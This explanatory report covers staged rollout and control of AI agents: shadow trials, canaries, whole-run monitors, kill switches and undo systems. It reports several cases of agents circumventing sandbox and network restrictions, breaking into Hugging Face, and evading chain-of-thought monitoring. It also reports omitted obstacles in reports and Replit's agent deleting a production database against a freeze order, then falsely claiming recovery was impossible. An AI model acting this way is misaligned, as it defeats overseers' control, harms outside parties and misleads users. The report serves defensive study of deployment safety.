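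### T-Tech's support agent

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech gave a support agent more authority in stages. The agent works in the same program as the human operators, clicking buttons, filling in forms and writing to customers.

T-Tech started with recordings instead of live shadowing. It logged operators' sessions, typically for at least a week, trained a model on them and tested whether the model could predict each recorded action. The model predicted the exact action, including details such as which button to click, 65% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would predict every action in a five-action session 12% of the time.

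The agent then worked in draft mode. It took harmless steps on its own, such as opening a screen, but an operator had to accept or correct each critical step, such as sending a message. The agent also had to handle customers' replies to messages it had written, which can't happen in shadow mode. Operators accepted 87% of its proposed clicks but only 51% of its messages.

The 65% and the acceptance rates are only approximate measures of correctness. A recording shows one way to solve a problem, so requiring an exact match undercounts good actions. An acceptance rate can include actions that the operator approved without much thought. It can also miss good ones, since 37.2% of the rejections T-Tech analysed came from operators' preferences or optional steps.

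The corrections were still useful for training. On a set of hard cases where operators had rejected the agent's suggestion, a model trained only on recordings matched the operator's correction 15% of the time. T-Tech raised this to 26% by adding 40,000 corrections to the training data.

T-Tech also trained a second model, called a critic, to estimate whether a critical action is correct. The agent acts alone only when the critic's score is above a threshold, which T-Tech sets so that operators would accept, for example, 90% of the actions that pass. Otherwise an operator takes over, and the agent resumes afterwards. At first an operator checked the end of every session, but T-Tech later let some finish without a check.

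In a one-week A/B test with about 15,500 customers in each group, the agent cut operators' time per customer by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. It handled 45% of sessions without an operator, and blinded reviewers found no significant difference between the groups in how correctly problems were solved. The 45% may include customers who gave up, because T-Tech counts a session as automated if the customer stops replying. In a separate test, removing the final check cut operators' time from 188 to 150 seconds. Borovkov and colleagues call this a 25% reduction, but their averages give 20%.

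T-Tech groups sessions by topic and can withdraw the agent's authority for one topic at a time. If quality or complaints on a topic breach their limits, the agent returns to draft mode for that topic until engineers have retrained it and reset the threshold. Rare topics stay in draft mode because they have too little data to train a reliable critic.

The shop could write a similar rule for refunds. If reviewers check 300 refunds that the agent proposed in shadow mode and find no serious mistakes, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such refunds contain serious mistakes. It might then let the agent issue refunds of up to $20 in one cell. The agent would return to shadow mode whenever its model or prompt changed.

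Promotion also ends the comparison with staff, because they no longer decide the cases that the agent handles. The shop could keep sending a random 5% of refund requests to staff, with the agent in shadow, to check whether the agent's judgement drifts away from theirs.

### A silent trial for blood cancer

A silent trial suits a task with a single decision, because there are no later steps for a different choice to affect. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) tested HemaGuide, an agent that reads a blood cancer patient's records and recommends a treatment. At Heidelberg University Hospital, a panel of specialists called a tumour board makes these decisions. For a month, HemaGuide processed each case the day before the board met, and the board did not see its recommendation.

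Of 92 consecutive cases, 64 met the trial's criteria. HemaGuide agreed with the board in 53 of those 64, or 82.8%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 72% to 90%. An earlier test on 555 past cases from a hospital in Munich gave 81.8% agreement, which makes the result more credible.

A recommendation counted as agreement if it scored at least 8 points out of 10, with up to 4 for the drugs, 2 for the aim of treatment, and 4 for dosing and the patient's risks. It could therefore get no points for the aim and still count. However, four of the 11 disagreements were alternative treatments consistent with the guidelines. If those were as good as the board's choices, HemaGuide's recommendations were acceptable in 89% of cases.

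HemaGuide invented no facts in the 64 cases, but a trial of that size can't rule out a rate as high as 4.6%. Zoller and colleagues also point out that tumour boards differ from one another, and that there is little data linking the boards' recommendations to patient outcomes. HemaGuide usually reached the same decision as this board, which is weaker evidence than improved patient health would be.

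### Cost, private data and missing reactions

Shadow mode uses computing power for answers that nobody receives. Statsig's *Shadow deployment* warns that copying can double the traffic on busy systems. The copied traffic can also harm live customers if both versions share a rate limit, because the supplier may then refuse calls made for those customers. The shop can avoid this by giving the shadow agent its own limit or by copying only some conversations. A random 1,000 conversations a day would be enough for many comparisons, and reviewers couldn't read many more.

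The agent also needs real customer data, although the customers get nothing in return. Statsig notes that shadow logs often contain the raw content of requests. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists related dangers, such as keeping sensitive prompts for longer than the rules allow, or sending them to an outside model in breach of patients' consent. HemaGuide ran on local computers to keep patients' records inside the hospital, with names replaced by codes. T-Tech masks personal details before it trains its models, but masking may hide details the agent needs to solve the case.

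A silent trial in a hospital may need formal approval. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, these studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review in the US, but the review board must decide whether the system counts as a medical device.

A harder problem is that nobody reacts to a shadow agent. In the Kenyan clinics, where clinicians did see the model's advice, 67 harmful recommendations ended up in the final records. In 118 visits, the advice also helped clinicians fully remove a risk that had been in their first notes. A silent trial could have found the harmful advice, but it couldn't have shown how often clinicians would follow it.

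Simulated users can fill part of this gap. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared people using a shopping assistant with language models that played the same customers. The models chose exactly the same product as the people in only 1.3% of cases. Every simulated customer put something in the basket, and the models judged the results more favourably than people did. Simulated customers could reveal that an assistant crashes or loses track of an order, but they would probably overstate how much people like it.

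Automatic grading of simulated conversations has a similar weakness. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested a support agent on invented scenarios. Automatic grades agreed with human grades 76–92% of the time on objective points, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

Shadow mode also misses faults that occur only when an action takes effect. If the payment system rejects refunds to expired cards, the shop won't find out while it blocks every refund. Allowing the writes would be worse, because customers could get two e-mails or two payments. A sandbox, which is a copy of the shop's systems with invented customers and money, lets the agent complete its actions safely. The shop has to keep the copy up to date, and the copy will contain only the problems that engineers thought to include.

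The shop can also replay recorded cases, as OpenAI did with a long-running model in 2026. Replay is easy to repeat, so the shop could test each new prompt on the same 1,000 conversations. But a recording contains only the information that somebody looked up at the time, so if the agent opens a different record, engineers have to supply an answer. FLASH, one of the read-only systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, received such answers when its developers tested it on 250 past incidents.

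Replay has the same limits as live shadowing for measuring outcomes. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's choices with doctors' prescriptions for 493 past hospital admissions. The model followed a set of prescribing rules more closely than the doctors did. The paper does not claim that the model's choices would have been better for patients, all of whom had taken what the doctors prescribed.

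## OpenAI's pause and restart of a long-running model in 2026

Shadow runs and replays test an agent only on situations that engineers have recorded or thought of. In 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model that can work on one problem for days, and this use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI stopped the model, strengthened its safeguards and restarted it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, gives the company's account.

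### From first use to restart

About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The rollout went like this:

1. OpenAI allowed limited use of the model inside the company and monitored it.
2. The model took unwanted actions. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got round it.
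3. OpenAI paused access.
4. Engineers turned the incidents into new tests. They also found that their models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to do better.
5. They added a monitor that reviews a whole run, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.
6. They replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards in place.
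7. OpenAI restored limited access and kept monitoring.

By 20 July, the model had been back in use for several weeks. OpenAI doesn't say when the pause began, how long it lasted or how many people used the model.

### Where the software comparison fails

Each step has a counterpart in an ordinary software rollout, but the match is imperfect:

| Software rollout | What OpenAI did | Difference |
|---|---|---|
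| First ring | Allowed limited internal use | The model could affect people outside the ring |
| Alarm | Noticed unwanted actions | People judged incidents, with no published threshold |
| Rollback | Paused access | The pause did not undo what the model had already done |
| Regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned | Built tests from the incidents and replayed some of them | The model may act differently each time |
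| New canary | Restored limited access | New training and new safeguards arrived together, without a control group |

Containment failed in the first ring during an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit them on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour getting round the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, and opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them, so their runs had shown little about whether the restrictions would hold.

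OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. In this case the other entrants gained a useful technique, but closing the pull request would have been just as ineffective if the model had published private data.

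A canary alarm usually goes off when a metric crosses a limit, but OpenAI mentions no such limit. People seem to have judged several incidents serious enough to stop the model. Relying on human judgment is reasonable for rare, serious failures, but it depends on somebody recognising the problem and being willing to interrupt useful work.

Error rates would have been little help because OpenAI had to judge whole runs, each lasting hours or days. If 20 people each start one three-day run at a time, they complete about seven runs a day. At that rate, they would need more than five months to collect the 1,140 runs that the online shop needed to detect a rise in failures from 2% to 4%.

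Rare mistakes are also more likely to occur in long runs. If one action in 10,000 is something the user would forbid, a support conversation of 20 actions has a 0.2% chance of including such an action, while a run of 5,000 actions has a 39% chance.

### Watching a whole run

Many safety controls check one action at a time and allow it, block it or ask the user. OpenAI found that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

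For example, suppose the shop's agent can refund up to $50 without approval, and a customer wants $400 back. The agent could issue eight $50 refunds, and each would pass the check. A per-order limit in the payment system could prevent this, but only if an engineer had thought to add one. A monitor that reads the whole run might notice the agent working around its limit, even by a method nobody had foreseen.

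OpenAI's monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

This pauses only one run, so an operator also needs a rule for when to roll back the whole version. OpenAI's July account doesn't include one. The shop could, for example, automatically withdraw a new agent after two confirmed cases of evading a limit within a week.

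False alarms can make alerts less effective. Suppose the agents complete 1,000 runs a week, five of which cross a boundary. If the monitor catches four of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless runs, users see about five false alarms for every real one. They may start to click "continue" out of habit, much as some Google engineers ignored failed canaries. The person waiting for the result may also be the wrong person to decide whether the run should continue.

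The monitor may become less reliable as models improve. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety document for two models it released in November 2026. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. According to thezvi, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch specific escape attempts, but monitoring the reasoning alone will soon have little value where it matters most. That prediction may be too pessimistic, but an operator would be wise to rely mainly on records of actions, which a model can't rephrase.

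### How much the restart evidence shows

OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions in the replay than before, but it gives no counts. It rated every miss as low severity. In one, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated that case as minor because nothing happened, the rating partly reflects luck.

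The replays also could not reproduce the original runs exactly, because models behave somewhat randomly and OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct the original environments. A replay tests the monitor only if the model misbehaves again. If the model repeats its mistake half the time, 20 replays give the monitor about ten chances to catch it. Even if the monitor caught all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such mistakes, at 95% confidence.

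The replayed incidents were also the kind that OpenAI had used to design the safeguards. Like a software regression test, the replay could show that OpenAI had dealt with known faults but could provide little evidence about unknown ones.

OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after the restart, but it does not give the number of runs, which would have made the result more informative. The company also says, again without figures, that improving results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

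All of this comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in appearing careful. But the account includes embarrassing details, such as the published pull request, so it's probably a fair description of what went wrong, though much weaker evidence of how often things go wrong now.

### Later pauses and restarts

OpenAI soon had to stop other work. In July, agents in one of its security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company admitted that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and the training of its most advanced models, and had not covered every run that used tools. The later pauses were much wider than the first:

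| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July | Runs of frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Engineers reviewed and restarted them one workload at a time |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Training restarted after two weeks, but the largest planned run was still on hold |
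| About 20 September | Training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable models | Training restarted on 1 October without internet access |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI scrapped it and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. That is true of training, but OpenAI had already paused internal use of the long-running model.

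In August, OpenAI also set a rule for serious alarms. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. If a critical security boundary may have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is stricter than leaving the decision to the user. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

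The September incident showed that having a rule for stopping a run doesn't ensure that it stops promptly. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. Staff were confused about whether they should stop it, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

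OpenAI then paused the work for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

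The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

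### A faster way to stop

In November, OpenAI announced a system that can stop a run without the model's cooperation. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every research job has an identification number. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output, and refuses if somebody has stopped the job. It also stops producing output if Control Room fails. The shop's refund permission should fail closed in the same way.

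CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only after someone decides to act. If an alert takes 30 minutes and the reviewers use their full 30 minutes, an agent can work for an hour before the shutdown starts. Control Room would have removed the mechanical part of September's delay, but not the confusion about whether to stop the run. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many stops result from false alarms.

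OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its public release. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at staying within its authorisation. GPT-6.1 Astra's successor performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the safety document that thezvi quotes. So OpenAI may have avoided a decline in alignment without improving on the model customers already had.

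Outsiders have little way to check such decisions. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that online commenters suspect a company could use a "safety pause" to cover for a training run that was going badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but its posts can't rule it out.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. In thezvi's view, the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman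 promised. It could still provide the first independent check on claims like those in the July post.

### The dispute over learning from deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It gives limited access to a system, learns from its use, and improves the safeguards before widening access. Its main argument is that no set of tests can anticipate every fault, which is also the usual argument for canary releases. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model supports this, since it found failures in use that its tests had missed.

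Critics object that people may be hurt by the failures the company learns from. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) collected responses to an earlier OpenAI post on the subject. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, said that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them, and called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The psychologist Gary Marcus said OpenAI should test its systems properly in a sandbox before releasing them.

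The 2026 case partly supports each side. OpenAI's first users were inside the company, and it paused the model before widening access, which answers part of Chaudhry's objection. But the model reached a public website before the safeguards were ready. Marcus's remedy would not have been enough either, because the sandbox also failed.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, but that some new systems may differ greatly from earlier ones. The long-running model was such a system, because OpenAI had designed its tests for models that worked for less time.

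An operator could make that step smaller by gradually increasing the length of runs as well as reach and permissions. Runs might be limited to 30 minutes at first, then two hours, then a day. OpenAI's model took an hour to reach GitHub, so a 30-minute limit would probably have stopped it first, but the record would still have shown its attempts. The drawback is that some faults, such as forgetting an early instruction, appear only in long runs.

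Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the company was treating its cautious, staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as a mistake. He was concerned that it was putting the burden of proof on people worried about danger, who would need overwhelming evidence that the danger was imminent before acting. By late 2026, OpenAI was acting on less evidence than that. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra over how well the model stayed within its authority, and its August rule requires staff to pause a suspicious run unless they can show that the alarm is false.

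OpenAI and Anthropic have since considered keeping some models permanently internal, according to an Axios report summarised in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Staff described unreleased models as harder to control, but neither company had announced a general halt. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not remove the risk, and the NanoGPT incident is a mild example of why.

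On 30 November, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The wait is mainly meant to slow the process by which models improve their successors, but it also serves as bake time. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems may surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits would make the steps between models smaller, which is the condition Trager set for learning from deployment.

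## Actions that cannot be rolled back, and other limits for AI agents

Progressive delivery assumes that the operator can restore the old state, that harm grows with the share of users exposed, and that the team tested the version that runs. All three assumptions can fail for AI agents because agents act on other people's systems and may change while they work.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

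Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's software enforced it. The app also used a single database for development and production, so the agent could reach live data while it was still building the app.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin soon posted that "the rollback did work" (LatestLY, *Replit AI Goes Rogue*). Accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports a restore from backup. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson credits "checkpoints",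 the copies of a project that Replit saves automatically. All three may describe one restore from a saved copy, and none mentions permanently lost records.

Lemkin could easily have believed the agent and given up. An operator therefore needs written recovery instructions that don't come from the agent, and should test them before an emergency. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is also poor evidence of the cause, since the same agent was wrong about the backups.

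A small rollout would not have protected Lemkin. Even if Replit had given the agent to one customer in a million, that customer could have lost a whole database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He offered a refund and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. Replit also made the agent search the company's documentation before it answers questions about recovery. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

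Replit's *Production Databases* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can still affect it indirectly, because Replit copies changes in the development database's structure to production when the user publishes the app. If the agent deletes a column of e-mail addresses and the user publishes without noticing, the live addresses are deleted too. The user can preview the change before publishing, or restore the database to an earlier moment afterwards.

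Restoring the database doesn't restore the app, and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that rolling back the app leaves the database unchanged by default, so the user has to restore both to matching points in time. Restoring a database also removes good data added after the restore point. If an agent deletes records at 2 p.m. and somebody notices at 5 p.m., going back to 1:59 p.m. erases three hours of new orders unless the operator saves them first and adds them back.

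### Undoable, offsettable and final actions

*Revisable by Design*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes between restoring an agent's context and restoring the outside world. The context, meaning the text the agent has read and written, is always recoverable because the software can cut it back to an earlier point. The outside world is only partly recoverable. An action is fully reversible if another action can return the world to exactly its earlier state.

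Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a holiday. It can release a flight hold for a full refund, cancel a hotel for a fee, but never unsend the confirmation e-mail. The online shop could sort its agent's actions in the same way, and release them in that order:

| Kind of action | Holiday example | Example at the shop | How the shop could release it |
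|---|---|---|---|
| Undoable | Holding a flight | Editing a product description | Early, with the old text saved |
| Offsettable | Booking a hotel with a cancellation fee | Charging a customer's card | Later, with a cap on each run |
| Final | Sending an e-mail | Sending a customer's address to another company | Last, with approval, or never |

The size of the possible harm also matters. An e-mail with the wrong opening hours cannot be undone but is nearly harmless, while a wrong charge of $10,000 can be offset with a refund but could leave a customer unable to pay rent. The shop might reasonably let the agent send routine e-mails before letting it make large charges.

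An action can also move down the table as time passes. The shop can undo a wrong price until somebody buys at that price. After that, it can only cancel the order or accept the loss. Replit can restore a production database for only seven days after a user removes it. An operator therefore has to notice a mistake while it can still be undone, which is difficult for delayed failures such as a wrong return deadline that customers discover three weeks later.

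### How undo systems work, and how well

A snapshot, a saved copy of a system at one moment, is simple to use, but restoring one also undoes everything that happened later. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this on changes that agents make to their own supporting software. Each test made one change followed by a legitimate one, and the system had to undo only the first. Full snapshots failed all 300 times. A program that a language model wrote to reverse the particular change succeeded in 81.0% of tests when the two changes affected different parts of the software, and in 43.7% when they affected the same part. Saving only the values that a change was about to overwrite worked best where engineers knew those values in advance.

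This favours small, specific records over large copies. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that a fixed script should carry out critical tasks and save the original state in an "undo file". The agent would choose what to do, and the script would do it.

A transaction groups several actions so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Cordon* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. Its software records changes that it can reverse, holds back anything that would leave the system, and checks the complete set before releasing it. This could catch the agent that gets round a $50 limit with eight separate refunds, because the check would cover all eight together.

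Holding back an action like this is called delayed execution. In Atomix, the booking agent reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, but the software only queues the e-mail and notifies the agent that it is queued. If the flight fails, the software cancels the other reservations and discards the e-mail. Delay is the only one of these methods that works for final actions, because it prevents them instead of reversing them. It can't help when the agent needs a reply, such as a photo from a customer, before it can continue.

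A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating action is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail. It also may not reverse every consequence. For example, a refund does not repay an overdraft fee that the wrong charge caused.

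Mohammadi and colleagues compared several of these methods on simulated customer service tasks at a shop, with a fault injected into 30% of the agent's tool calls. They counted a task as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or half-finished changes behind:

| Method | Clean successes |
|---|---|
| Atomix, which combines transactions, delay and compensation | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 16 of 30 (53%) |
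| Six others, including compensation alone | 0–7% |

Atomix and checkpoint replay did equally well here. Atomix did better in other tests, including one in which it stopped all 500 e-mails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. The fault rate was far higher than most operators would see, so the 57% is weak evidence about ordinary use.

The e-mail result depends on engineers labelling each tool correctly. If they label the e-mail tool as reversible, Atomix sends the message at once. Every action also has to pass through Atomix, which would be hard to guarantee for an agent that can run shell commands, because one command could send an e-mail or delete a file.

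Retries cause another kind of damage. Suppose the shop's payment system issues a $40 refund but its confirmation gets lost. The agent sees an error and tries again, and the customer gets $80. *UndoBench* (2026) tested agents by dropping such confirmations and found severe duplication. Its 5,760 trials covered only 12 independent groups of tasks, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique number, so the payment system can recognise a repeated request. Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause the same problem if the software has no record of which actions already took effect.

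Agents rarely repair their mistakes without help. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that agents operating a computer restored an earlier state on their own in fewer than 1% of cases on average. Explicit recovery instructions helped general-purpose models considerably, but were much less helpful for open-source models trained mainly to complete tasks. The surrounding software should therefore handle undo, because it can do so whether or not the agent recognises a mistake.

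Undo systems are also still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and most of those could not undo effects on outside systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compared newer recovery systems and found that none removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached an outside service. In August 2025, the security company Rubrik released a commercial tool that reverses agents' changes to files, databases and code, but its head of AI warned that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo.

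Some errors cannot be repaired, and an agent should say so. The benchmark *SecondChance* (2026) labels each error as repairable, impossible to repair, or unknown, and scores an agent's honesty about the error separately from the repair. Replit's agent would have failed on honesty even though the data was recovered.

### Harm without any customers

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The system under test harmed an outside company even though its rollout was at 0% and no customer had access to it.

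The formula for failures in a staged release multiplies by the share of traffic exposed, so it would predict no harm here. Multiplying by traffic share works for a faulty search page, which affects only the people who open it. An agent can harm anyone whose systems it can reach, so its permissions and network access determine its blast radius.

Suppose the online shop has 500,000 customers and compares two agents:

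| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Five staff, as a test | Every customer, in 20,000 conversations a day |
| What it can read | The whole customer database | Only the record of the customer it is talking to |
| Possible leak | 500,000 records in one bad run | 400 records a day, if 2% of conversations leak one |

Agent B would need more than three years to leak as many records as Agent A could in an afternoon, yet the shop's rollout dashboard would show Agent A at 0% and Agent B at 100%.

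The shop should therefore apply production limits to an agent from its first test. The test agent can work with invented customer records, hold no real credentials, and connect only to a short list of addresses. Cells help in the same way only if each has its own credentials and network connections.

A cap on each run limits the damage from a single mistake. If the shop's agent could delete no more than 50 records per run without approval, a fault like the one at Replit would delete at most 50 records instead of about 2,400. The cap has to count records rather than commands, because one command can delete an entire table. The shop also needs a cap on the total across all agents, since 1,000 agents with a $50 limit each could still spend $50,000.

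Monitoring also has to cover harm to people who aren't customers. An ordinary canary compares error rates and complaints among the operator's own customers, so it could show no problems while the agent attacked somebody else. The shop can record every outgoing connection and stop any run that tries to reach an address not on the approved list, even if the attempt fails.

These controls don't remove the problem. Network restrictions can have unknown gaps, as OpenAI found again in September 2026. Some agents also need open internet access to do useful work, and an operator can't list in advance every site that a research agent might visit. For such an agent, a small rollout limits the number of runs, but each run can still harm people who never agreed to take part.

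### When the agent changes during its canary

A canary measures one version, but an agent's model, prompt, tools and memory can all change separately. If a company changes its agent's prompt once a week on average, its tools every two weeks and its model every four weeks, all at random times, a week-long canary has only a 17% chance of ending with the same prompt, tools and model it started with. The agent's memory may change in every run.

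An agent that can edit its own prompt or tools makes this worse, because it might change in response to the canary. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposed a procedure in November for such agents. Each change passes through four states:

1. **Candidate.** The operator freezes the proposed version.
2. **Audit passed.** The version has done well on fresh test cases that nobody used to design it, and has met fixed requirements such as limits on its tools.
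3. **Canary.** The version runs with limits on its users, tools, data, number of tool calls, running time and budget.
4. **Committed.** The version becomes the permanent one, if it met canary criteria that the operator set beforehand.

The agent is not allowed to change itself during the canary. If it has to, each new version counts as a new candidate and normally restarts the canary. The previous version replaces a candidate that fails, though Lonkar notes that this can't reverse final actions.

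To pass the audit, a version must be meaningfully better than the current one on at least one goal. On abilities that the operator wants to protect, Lonkar compares it with a fixed reference version so that small losses don't add up. If each update could be 2 points worse than the one before, ten updates could lower the score by 20 points. When the operator replaces the reference, the new reference must pass a comparison with the old one. With a tolerance of 2 points for each candidate and 1 point for each replacement, the agent could be at most 5 points below the original after three replacements, provided the statistical assumptions hold.

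The audit also allows for a grader that is too generous, such as a language model that likes the new version's style. It tests the grader against a more trustworthy method, such as human review, on a separate sample. The version passes only if this lower bound on its improvement exceeds the required minimum:

lower bound = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − [w + √(8 ln(1/c) / m)]

Here d is the average improvement according to the grader over n cases, and w is the grader's average generosity over m other cases. The two square roots allow for chance, and e and c are the error probabilities the operator accepts in each part.

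Suppose a new version is actually 10 points worse, out of 100, but the grader overrates it by 25 points, so it seems 15 points better. With 20,000 cases in each sample and e and c at 0.5%, the margins are 2.3 and 4.6 points. The lower bound is 15 − 2.3 − 25 − 4.6, or about −17, so the version fails. Without the correction for the grader's generosity, the bound would be about +13, and the version would pass a requirement of 5 points.

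Lonkar tested this with simulated scores in 3,000 campaigns, each with ten candidate versions. When the grader was 25 points too generous, the uncorrected audit accepted at least one harmful version in 2,997 campaigns, and the corrected audit in none. When the grader was at most 10 points too generous, neither audit accepted a harmful version. The correction failed when the sample used to check the grader was unrepresentative. That sample made the grader seem only 5 points too generous when the real figure was 25, and the corrected audit accepted a harmful version in all 3,000 campaigns.

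The simulation covered only the audit, with no real agent or canary, so there is no experimental evidence yet for the rule against self-modification. The rule still makes sense, because an operator can't draw a conclusion about a version that stopped running halfway through the measurement.

The audit also needs many cases. In Lonkar's example, reliably accepting a version that beats the required minimum by 10 points takes 84,564 cases per measure for the first candidate and 231,929 for the hundredth. Checking the grader accounts for 67,651 of the first candidate's cases, and would take people about 5,600 hours at five minutes a case. Few operators could spend that long on a new line in a prompt. They could use the four states with a simpler audit and accept weaker guarantees.

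Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a similar sequence on a simulated robot arm, with shadow running before each new skill became active. Installing new skills directly gave 72.9% task success, but by the sixth round 60% of activations were unsafe. The staged process had 67.4% task success and no unsafe activations. Shadow running revealed 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests had missed. Rollback alone would not have been enough, because it succeeded in only 79.8% of cases where a skill's behaviour drifted after activation.

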